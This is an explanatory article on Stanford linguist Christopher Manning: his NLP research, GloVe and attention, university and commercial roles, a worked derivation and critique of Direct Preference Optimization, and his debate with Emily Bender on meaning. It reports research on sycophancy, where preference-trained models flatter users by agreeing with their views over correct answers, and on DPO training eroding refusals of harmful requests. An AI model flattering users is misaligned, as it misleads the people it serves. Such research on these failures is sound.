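# Christopher Manning of Stanford: language research, Direct Preference Optimization and views on AI risk

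## Who is Christopher Manning, and what has he led?

Christopher Manning is an Australian linguist and computer scientist, and a professor of both subjects at Stanford University. Since the early 1990s he has worked on getting computers to learn human language from examples. His research group produced a widely used way of representing words as numbers, and a form of "attention", a component of today's chatbots. He is also a co-author of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots on people's preferences between answers. He directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) from 2018 to 2025 and helped found the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). He has argued publicly that engineering and law can manage the serious risks of AI.

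Manning works in natural language processing (NLP), the study and building of computer systems that analyse or produce human language. These systems include translation programs, search engines and language models. Language models, now used for most tasks in the field, are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "She put the kettle on the", a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, with a high probability for "stove" and a very low one for "Tuesday".

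The network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. During training, a program compares each prediction with the actual next word and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can answer questions and write. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand well-written answers to medical questions.

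### From grammar rules to neural networks

When Manning was an undergraduate at the Australian National University in the mid-1980s, NLP programs relied on hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. In Stanford Engineering's 2024 profile, *Laying the foundation for today’s generative AI*, he recalls coming to believe even then that computers should learn from language data instead. Stanford had no NLP programme when he enrolled there for a doctorate in linguistics. He specialised in syntax and worked on the side at Xerox PARC, a nearby corporate research centre. Researchers there were beginning to search for patterns in digital text, which companies such as Xerox, IBM and AT&T bought from news organisations on reels of tape. A collection might contain a couple of million words.

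This was the start of statistical NLP, which replaces fixed rules with probabilities estimated from text. In the sentence "She ate the pasta with a fork", grammar alone allows the fork to be part of the dish. A program that has counted how often words occur together, and found "fork" more often with "ate" than with "pasta", can work out that she used the fork to eat.

Manning finished his doctorate in 1994. According to the Stanford NLP Group's *Bios for Christopher Manning*, a collection of biographies he has supplied for talks and web pages since 1999, he worked at Carnegie Mellon University until 1996 and the University of Sydney until 1999, then returned to Stanford as an assistant professor of computer science and linguistics. At Carnegie Mellon he was the first faculty member to teach statistical NLP. He also continued to work in theoretical linguistics, publishing a book in 1996 on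 ergativity, the pattern in some languages where the subject of "she slept" takes the same form as the object of "I saw her".

Through the 2000s, Manning worked mainly on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). His biographies from those years stress the use of "rich linguistic features" alongside machine learning. These are clues that a researcher designs by hand, such as whether a word ends in "-ing" or follows a preposition.

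Neural networks made much of that craft unnecessary, because they learn their own clues from data. Manning took them up around 2010. Percy Liang, a Stanford colleague, told Stanford Engineering that the idea met "fierce resistance" in the field, and credited Manning with early work showing that networks could do better than the older methods. Manning was arguing against a style of research in which he had made his name. He does not claim to have originated either change, and attributes his success to moving quickly into new approaches that he expected to work.

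His group's first neural systems still drew on linguistics, following the grammatical tree of a sentence. They combined the numbers for two neighbouring words into numbers for the phrase, then combined phrases, until one set of numbers represented the whole sentence. The system could use those numbers to judge, say, whether a film review was favourable. Later language models dropped the explicit tree, but two other results from the group lasted longer.

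### Word vectors and attention

GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Manning published in 2014, gives every word a vector, that is, a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long. The method starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large body of text. A program then adjusts the vectors until, for each pair of words i and j, this holds as nearly as possible:

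wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i. The vector wᵢ represents word i, and cⱼ represents word j as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the vectors' matching entries and adding the results. The terms bᵢ and dⱼ adjust for some words being common everywhere.

Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two entries each, that "tea" is (0.9, 0.1), "coffee" is (0.8, 0.2) and "gravel" is (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0.74 for tea with coffee and 0.18 for tea with gravel. Tea and coffee score higher because both turn up near "cup" and "hot", even though nobody has labelled them as drinks. This lets a program apply what it learns about one word to similar words. For example, a program that has seen many complaints about cold coffee can make a fair guess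 about a complaint that mentions cold tea. The weakness of GloVe is that it gives each word a single vector, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money have the same one.

Early neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one vector and produced the translation from that, which worked poorly for long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, a step that draws on all the words of the original each time the system produces a new word. Minh-Thang Luong, Hieu Pham and Manning published a simpler version in 2015.

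Say the system is translating "the black cat sleeps" into French and has reached the point where "chat" should come. It holds a vector h for its own current state and a vector s for each English word. It scores each English word by multiplication:

score = hᵀ W s

W is a table of weights that training adjusts, and the simplest version omits it. The system turns the four scores into shares that add up to one, perhaps 0.85 for "cat" and 0.05 for each of the others. It then averages the English vectors in those proportions, so the next French word depends mostly on "cat". Bahdanau and colleagues had computed the score with a small extra neural network, which is slower than multiplying. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, also computes its scores by multiplication.

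Manning's group supplied versions of two important parts of language models, word vectors and attention, that were simple and good enough for many others to adopt. Stanford Engineering credits this work with leading to models such as ChatGPT. That credit is generous, because other groups had neural word vectors and attention first, and researchers at Google designed the transformer.

### Teaching, software and students

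Manning has also influenced the field through his textbooks and teaching. He wrote *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* (1999) with Hinrich Schütze, and *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008), which covers the methods behind search engines, with Prabhakar Raghavan and Schütze. According to his Stanford NLP Group web page, *Christopher Manning*, he taught CS224N, Stanford's course on NLP with neural networks, nearly every year from 2000 to 2024. Hundreds of thousands of people have watched the lectures online. In 2012 he, Bengio and Socher gave the first tutorial on deep learning for NLP at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society.

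His group also released its software for free, including CoreNLP and Stanza, which mark the parts of speech, names and grammatical relations in raw text. He is a principal developer of Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating grammar consistently across languages, so that a label such as "subject" means the same in Finnish as in Japanese. Dan Jurafsky, another Stanford linguist and computer scientist, recalls that putting such tools online was unusual twenty or thirty years ago. Jurafsky also calls Manning possibly the most influential figure in NLP and by far its most cited. The claim about influence is a close colleague's judgement in a profile published by their own university, though the claim about citations can be checked by counting them.

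Manning's former doctoral students include Dan Klein, who became a professor at Berkeley, Danqi Chen, who became a professor at Princeton, and Socher, who founded the search company You.com. Manning is no longer taking new students. His honours include the 2024 IEEE John von Neumann Medal, ACL Test of Time Awards in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and election in 2025 to both the US National Academy of Engineering and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

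### Posts at Stanford

Manning founded the Stanford NLP Group, whose professors and students did most of the work above. In 2018 he became director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), succeeding the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li. SAIL is larger than the NLP Group and much older. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI as a discipline, set it up in 1963, and it studies robotics and computer vision as well as language. On 5 February 2025 the laboratory named the machine-learning researcher Carlos Guestrin as Manning's successor. Duong (2025), in *Carlos Guestrin named as new Director of the Stanford AI Lab!*, thanked Manning for leading it through a period of "enormous growth". Later that month SAIL became a joint laboratory of HAI and the Computer Science Department, according to Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence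 Lab (SAIL)* (2025).

The director's job seems to be more about supporting researchers than directing them. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), Guestrin described it as helping students, faculty and staff, bringing on junior professors, keeping the lab collaborative and sharing its ideas with the world, with the aim to "shepherd the group". Professors in a university laboratory generally choose their own research and raise much of the money for it, so a SAIL director has far less say over what gets built than the head of research at an AI company. Manning's seven years in the post are therefore evidence of his standing among colleagues, but only weak evidence of what he thinks researchers should work on.

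HAI started in 2019 and brings together researchers from across the university to work on technology, policy and education. Its first directors were Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy. Guestrin names Manning and Li among the core people who came from SAIL to start HAI, and Manning describes himself as a co-founder. Manning was also an associate director of HAI, and still held that title when he left SAIL in February 2025. His biographies from later that year are inconsistent about whether he kept it. Since at least March 2026, he has listed himself as co-founder and Senior Fellow.

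Christopher Manning is the Thomas M. Siebel Professor in Machine Learning, Professor of Linguistics and of Computer Science, and Senior Fellow at Stanford HAI, according to his own page, which he last changed on 28 June 2026. Some other Stanford pages are out of date. HAI's profile page, *Christopher Manning*, has continued to list him as associate director and as head of the Stanford AI Lab (SAIL), and in June 2026 SAIL's *About Us* page still carried a director's letter signed by him.

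### Commercial roles

Manning is also a general partner at AIX Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups and whose partners include Socher. He was an investment partner there in 2024, and his biography for a 2025 talk describes the work as finding, choosing and mentoring young companies. The firm had announced his move to general partner by July 2025, and according to another headline on its website, he was taking leave from Stanford to work there. AIX Ventures raised $202 million for its second fund. General partners normally share in the profits of the funds they run.

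He is also a distinguished member of the technical staff at Moonlake AI, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026). Moonlake, which had about 18 people in spring 2026, builds world models, which are systems that predict how a scene will change when somebody acts in it. Its first market is video games, and it hopes to train robots later.

On a podcast that year, Latent Space's *Moonlake*, Manning explained why a specialist in language would take this up. Most rival systems learn from the pixels of video. Moonlake works with game engines and symbolic descriptions, which can record that a cup is on a table without tracking every pixel of it. Manning argued that language lifted human thought above that of chimpanzees by supplying such abstractions, and that a system with access to them might need a hundred-thousandth of the data. He called this a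 bet. It fits a puzzle he has raised before, which is why a child can become a good user of language after perhaps 50 million words when the best models take in trillions.

These roles give Manning a financial interest in how governments treat AI companies and in whether the public thinks the technology is manageable. That does not make his arguments wrong, but readers should know about it. When South Australia appointed him to its Royal Commission into AI in October 2026, the Government of South Australia's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) listed his Stanford positions but not AIX or Moonlake, though it mentioned that a fellow commissioner had worked with OpenAI. The biography on his own page also omits AIX and Moonlake.

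Such ties are common among senior AI academics. Guestrin is now co-chief executive of Noeri, a company he founded with another Stanford professor, Yejin Choi. Dina (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that its investors include the chipmaker Nvidia.

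## How does Direct Preference Optimization work, and how well?

A language model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with a wrong answer or another question. DPO steers such a model towards the answers people want by training it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the answer a judge preferred marked in each pair. DPO grew out of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and is easiest to understand as a shorter version of it.

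### The three steps of RLHF

Developers begin by fine-tuning the model on good example answers, which teaches it to follow instructions.

Next, the model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people mark the better answer in each pair. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. They assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and converts the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

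P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and r is the score. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. If one answer scores 3 and the other 2, the formula predicts that judges will pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

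Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its training data, so training for score alone can produce strange text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the score when the new model diverges from it.

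This last step causes most of the difficulty. It needs several large networks at once, the model must keep writing answers throughout training, and the outcome is sensitive to many settings. DPO drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains directly on the marked pairs.

### From the reward to the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that RLHF already had. Over the answers that the model writes, training should make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

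r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The number β sets the price of moving away.

The problem has an exact solution, which earlier researchers had worked out:

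π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best possible model, π*, multiplies each answer's probability in the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of those products over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two answers, each with a probability of 50% in the reference model, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the better answer's probability rises to 73%. With β = 0.1, it rises above 99.99%, because a smaller β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model.

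The proof substitutes π* into the original quantity, which gives β log Z(x) − β log [π(y|x)/π*(y|x)]. Training cannot change Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the reward and the reference model. The average of the remaining logarithm is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Nobody can use this solution directly, because Z(x) has far too many terms. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the model:

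r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it. That leaves a formula for people's choices in which the only unknown is the language model itself. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair, the number that training tries to reduce:

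loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Inside the outer brackets, the first term is the implied reward of the preferred answer and the second is that of the rejected one. Their difference is the margin. σ converts the margin into the probability that a judge would choose y⁺, and −log converts that probability into a penalty, which is close to zero when the probability is close to one. Training averages this penalty over all the pairs. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to these log-ratios, which serve as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry formula has an equivalent in this log-ratio form, with the same preferences and the same best model.

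At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the margin becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47. If the two log-probabilities instead fall by 1 and 6, the margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 6), again 0.5, and the loss is the same, although the preferred answer now has only 37% of its original probability. Much of the later criticism of DPO concerns this property: the loss depends on the gap between the two answers, not on whether the preferred one became more likely.

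The loss also makes a pair change the model's weights a lot if the model ranks it the wrong way round, and only a little if the model already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting of pairs, the model's output could degenerate.

### The original experiments

The largest model in the paper had six billion weights, which was small even in 2023. The first experiment was the cleanest test of the mathematics, though the task was very easy. GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, had to complete film reviews favourably. A program that classifies reviews as positive or negative labelled the pairs of completions, so the researchers knew the true reward and could measure how much of it each method gained at a given distance from the reference model. DPO gained the most at every distance, beating even a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier's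 score.

The second task was to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit, using the six-billion-weight GPT-J. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO's results also declined less when the researchers made the models' word choice more random. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of 272 responses. GPT-4, judging the same comparison, chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when it was also asked which summary was more concise, but 47% when it was not. DPO's advantage on the Reddit posts was therefore narrow. It led more clearly on news articles, which were absent from the preference training. There, its summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO.

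For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, again with GPT-4 as the judge. They reported no win rate against PPO because they could not find settings at which a publicly available PPO model did better than the base Pythia model. As a stand-in, they generated 128 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did at least as well as this computationally demanding procedure, but the experiment does not show how it would have compared with a competent PPO model.

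According to the contribution statement in the DPO paper, Rafael Rafailov derived the DPO loss and proved its theoretical properties. Archit Sharma started the discussion of alternatives to PPO, organised much of the experimental work and led the training for the film-review and summarisation experiments. Eric Mitchell wrote the first working version, trained the larger models and ran the human study. Manning, Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon supervised, suggested ideas and experiments, and helped with the writing. Manning therefore deserves a supervisor's share of the credit for DPO, whose central derivation was Rafailov's. DPO does resemble the simplified attention that Manning's group published in 2015, in that both replaced a cumbersome computation with one that many more people could run.

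### Training for truth

DPO requires a preferred response in each pair, which software can choose instead of a person. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, including Manning and Finn, used this approach to reduce false statements. They had a model write several short biographies of the same person. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, such as a birthplace or a date, and a smaller model checked every claim against Wikipedia. In each pair, they marked the biography with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. They did the same with answers to medical questions, then trained with DPO.

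They also tried a version without Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, the model answered it 20 times, and they measured its confidence by the share of answers that agreed. This works to the extent that models' answers vary more on things they get wrong.

The preprint reported error rates 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers than those of Llama-2-Chat, a Meta chatbot of the same size trained with ordinary RLHF. For the conference version, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used larger test sets and reported reductions of 53% and 50%. Their results table implies a reduction of only 47% for biographies, where the share of wrong claims fell from 22.6% to 12.0%. For medical answers, the share fell from 38.1% to 19.1%.

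The comparison somewhat favors the new models, because they had trained on exactly these two kinds of question, while Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant. When the researchers applied the same training to Llama-2-Chat itself, errors fell by about a fifth for biographies and an eighth for medical answers. The training could also make the writing less fluent. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained model more fluent than its starting point in only 33% of samples, though the version trained on confidence did much better. Human fact-checking in the preprint supported the automatic checker's finding of improved accuracy, with the accuracy of biographies rising from 58% before the training to 85% after it.

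Ordinary preference data offers no such protection, because people do not reliably choose the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's own views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one. A model that learns these preferences perfectly will flatter its users, whether it is trained with DPO or RLHF, because the fault is in the data.

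Fine-tuning on correct answers does not fully prevent false statements either. *FLAME* (2024), a Meta study, found that the usual training process often leads to more false statements, and that training on unfamiliar knowledge can encourage them. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) similarly found that a model became more accurate when fine-tuned on facts it had already learned well, but that fine-tuning on poorly learned facts made it miss other questions it could have answered. Tian and colleagues partly avoided the problem by letting the model choose between its own answers. Correcting a single fact inside a model is a separate task called model editing.

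### Where DPO fails

The preferred answer can also become less likely in practice, as it does in the worked example above. Razin, Malladi and colleagues, including Manning's former student Danqi Chen, studied this in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" and other words became more likely. Similar words have similar vectors inside the model, and DPO pushes along the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected words. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of their shared negative meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

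The same thing can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and compliant answers became more likely. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most, as measured from the model's internal vectors, prevented the drop. So did adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability, though refusals rose less than with filtering.

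A fall in the probability of preferred answers can be harmless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) had already responded to earlier reports of the effect. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so almost any movement away from it makes those answers less likely on average. In the paper's experiments, summaries improved as their probability fell, up to a point. The two papers are compatible because the damage depends on which answers gain the lost probability. A shift towards better summaries does no harm, but a shift towards fulfilling a request for a weapon does.

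Too much DPO training can make a model's answers worse. Ordinary RLHF has a similar problem because its reward model only approximates what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how pushing too hard for the reward model's score lowers true quality. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that quality still rises and then falls. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries at seven values of β, which sets the penalty for leaving the reference model. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, declined less than the smallest. So did models trained with IPO, a variant of the loss that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. DPO also tends to produce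 increasingly long answers, but correcting for length did not solve the problem. Developers can stop training early or raise β, but they have to judge actual answers to know when, because the loss barely tracked answer quality.

The most direct challenge to DPO is that PPO may work better when experts run it. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with PPO and with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was much wider on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Code Llama 34B, a Meta model for writing programs, solved 15.2% of the test problems after ordinary fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. Since the model could already solve some problems before DPO, the zero looks like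 the result of a collapsed training run and probably overstates the general difference between the methods.

Xu and colleagues trace the weakness to the fixed data. With three possible answers and one recorded preference, for A over B, training can minimize the loss by driving B's probability to zero while giving 90% to C, which no judge has seen. PPO has the model write new answers during training, so the penalty applies to C as soon as it appears. Their partial repair is iterative DPO, in which the model repeatedly writes new answers and a reward model labels them. This brings back the reward model and the answer-writing that DPO was supposed to remove. On a safety test, four rounds produced safe answers 99.9% of the time, against 99.5% for PPO, but the answers were much less helpful. On CodeContests, iterative DPO reached only 3.2%.

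DPO still has a practical advantage despite these results. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), another comparison, describes DPO as faster, easier to engineer and needing less computing power. PPO can also easily go wrong. In Xu and colleagues' tests on introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut the model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. They raised it to 44.4% by rescaling the learning signal, using much larger batches of examples and slowly updating the reference model. A team without that expertise could well get better results from DPO.

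### Present use

Developers increasingly choose a training method according to whether a program can check the answer. In mathematics and code, a program often can, by checking the final number or running tests. Reinforcement learning can then use the result as its reward, without preference data or a reward model whose errors could distort training. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach prominent in January 2025 with R1, which learned to reason largely by attempting such problems.

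Preference training remains useful for qualities that no program can check, such as the kindness of a condolence letter. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training recipes, used DPO in Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025), after the initial fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory, still presents RLHF and DPO as the two standard ways to learn from preferences. Researchers also continue to modify DPO. *PORT* (November 2026), for example, proposes giving different weights to individual tokens within an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their full training recipes, so it is unknown how much DPO contributes to the strongest commercial models.

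## What do language models know, and can it be corrected?

A language model first learns from text alone, without seeing or touching the things words name. Linguists disagree about whether it can learn what words mean this way. Manning thinks it can, at least in part. His most prominent opponent is Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of text can teach meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between a form, such as marks on a page or sounds, and something outside language, the speaker's communicative intent. On their account, understanding a sentence means working out what the speaker wanted to convey.

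Their best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and typing to each other through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built from coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, so it cannot help.

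Bender and Koller gave this request to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got back suggestions to punch the bear and run to the store. The model also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts. They thought such arithmetic was beyond any model trained purely on text.

This prediction was wrong. GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers in 2020. Bender and Koller had argued that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that finds the rule behind addition does not have to memorise every sum. The bear is also a poor test because most people have never fought one either, and their advice would come from things they had heard or read, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Language Hat's *Linguist vs. Chatbots*.

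These failures don't refute the argument from definition. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system trained only on language has no direct evidence of that link. But this version of the argument is hard to test, because any success could be explained away as not requiring understanding. Bender and Koller wrote that if a program learned to translate accurately from unpaired texts in two languages, it would seem to contradict them, but the conclusion might instead be that accurate translation does not require understanding.

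They also limited their claim to training on form alone, and accepted that photographs, or programs paired with their results, could supply some meaning. Many current chatbots have learned from images, the results of running code and people's preferences between answers. The octopus argument therefore applies little to them, whether or not it is sound.

### Manning's reply

In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning (2022) proposed that a word's meaning comes from its network of connections to other things, which can be objects in the world or other words. He rejected the idea that meaning is all or nothing, and argued that a denser network gives better understanding.

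His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has some idea of what the word means, and someone who has also heard one has a fuller idea. Someone who has only been told that it resembles an oboe can still connect the word to India, reeds and music. A reader who has only seen the word in a novel's wedding scene where shehnai players perform may know cultural associations that the person who held the instrument doesn't. Manning concluded from this that language models undoubtedly learn meanings, but that their meanings and knowledge are often very incomplete and need other kinds of data.

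This fits the way people talk about partial understanding, but the example assumes too much. The person reading the novel already knows from experience what music and pipes are, and can attach the new word to them. A language model starts with no words connected to experience. Bender and Koller cite an older version of this problem from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a person who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese dictionary because every definition leads only to more Chinese. Manning's essay does not explain how a network made entirely of words gets its first connection to the world. His conclusion and Bender and Koller's also depend equally on their respective definitions.

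*You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), an article in *New York* magazine, describes a July 2022 conference panel where Bender and Manning disagreed about how children learn language. Bender argued that children learn it through their relationships with caregivers, while Manning compared their learning to a language model's self-supervised training, in which the text itself supplies the right answers. He also called the information in facial expressions and head movements "marginal".

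The evidence on children favours Bender. In studies that she and Koller cite, English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television, and toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object but not from one behind a screen. These studies do not show that a machine has to learn the same way, particularly one trained on far more text than any child hears.

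Manning told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world is a "narrow position", though not a completely invalid one. Asked to define meaning himself, he said it was difficult. He also conceded that his case was not a very formal argument, and said that what the models can do simply "hits you".

Weil's article makes Manning's view sound more extreme than it is. Weil wrote that Manning believes language need not refer to anything outside itself, and that he had proposed the term "distributional semantics" for the idea that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts where it appears. That idea dates from the 1950s and underlies word vectors such as GloVe. Manning defends it in his essay as a real theory of meaning, but his own proposal explicitly includes connections to objects.

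Neither side has moved much. In *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, a set of slides from 2024, Bender called it "obvious" that language models do not understand. Manning has become more enthusiastic, with reservations. In *Large Language Models in 2025*, slides for a Stanford workshop, Manning (2025) wrote that a large enough model no longer looks like statistical prediction but like a machine that understands language and the world. A few slides later, discussing legal research tools that invent facts even when given the relevant documents, he wrote that models "don't understand well what they read". The two statements are compatible if understanding comes in degrees, but he offers no way to measure it.

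Manning's 2025 slides say AI still needs breakthroughs in world models, memory for events, planning, deliberate reasoning and learning from less data. Speaking for Moonlake AI on Latent Space in 2026, he added that a world model should predict the results of an action minutes ahead. Realistic video is not enough, since a system can draw a convincing bowling alley without predicting which pins will fall.

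He also disagreed there with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who regards language as a low-bandwidth way to communicate and vision as the basis of intelligence. LeCun argues that a model which writes one token after another cannot hold a consistent picture of the world. Manning replied that although the model writes in sequence, all its weights together encode what it has learned, so they could plausibly form the basis of a world model. That answers LeCun's objection in principle, but experiments are needed to establish whether a particular model's weights contain a world model.

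### Looking for grammar inside a model

Manning's best-known experiment of this kind concerns grammar. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), Manning and John Hewitt, then his doctoral student, studied BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in missing words. They tested whether BERT's internal vectors recorded the structure of a sentence even though nobody had taught it grammar.

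Linguists often draw that structure as a tree of links between words. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", a single link joins "keys" to "vanished", because the keys did the vanishing. "Cabinet" stands right beside "vanished" but is further away in the tree. Hewitt and Manning looked for a way of measuring distance between BERT's vectors that would match the distance in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

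Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors that BERT produces for the two words in that sentence. B is a table of numbers that stretches and rotates the vectors, and the double bars mean the length of the result. Training uses sentences that people have annotated, and it adjusts B but not BERT. For a new sentence, the researchers computed the distance between every pair of words, joined the closest words into a tree and compared it with the annotators' tree.

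With the larger version of BERT, the method recovered 82.5% of the links. Joining each word to its neighbour recovered about 49%, and applying the method to a network with largely random weights recovered about 60%. The second comparison is more informative because it shows how much the method can achieve without a model that has learned grammar.

That figure of 60% also illustrates the main objection to probes. A probe trains on annotated sentences, so it may learn the grammar from them and use the vectors only to tell the words apart. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe that predicts them well must be memorising them.

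On the real task of identifying parts of speech, a small neural network and a simpler linear probe both scored about 97%. On the random labels, the network still scored about 93%, while the linear probe fell to about 71%. The network's success therefore revealed little about the model. The structural probe is also linear, which makes its result more credible, although this experiment did not test it directly.

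The result refutes the idea that such models record only which words tend to appear near each other. It does not refute Bender and Koller, who cite it and accept that a system could learn syntax from form alone. Even a good probe shows only that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it when it generates text.

### Changing one fact

Knowledge stored in a model's weights can become outdated and need correcting. A model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as Britain's prime minister after Boris Johnson has replaced her. Retraining is expensive, and fine-tuning on the single correction tends to overfit, so the model may start to answer "Boris Johnson" to other questions, or get the original question wrong when it is reworded.

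Model editing aims to avoid both problems. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, including Manning, set three requirements. The edited model should give the new answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", give the same answer to "Who is the UK PM?", and leave its answer about Lionel Messi's football team unchanged.

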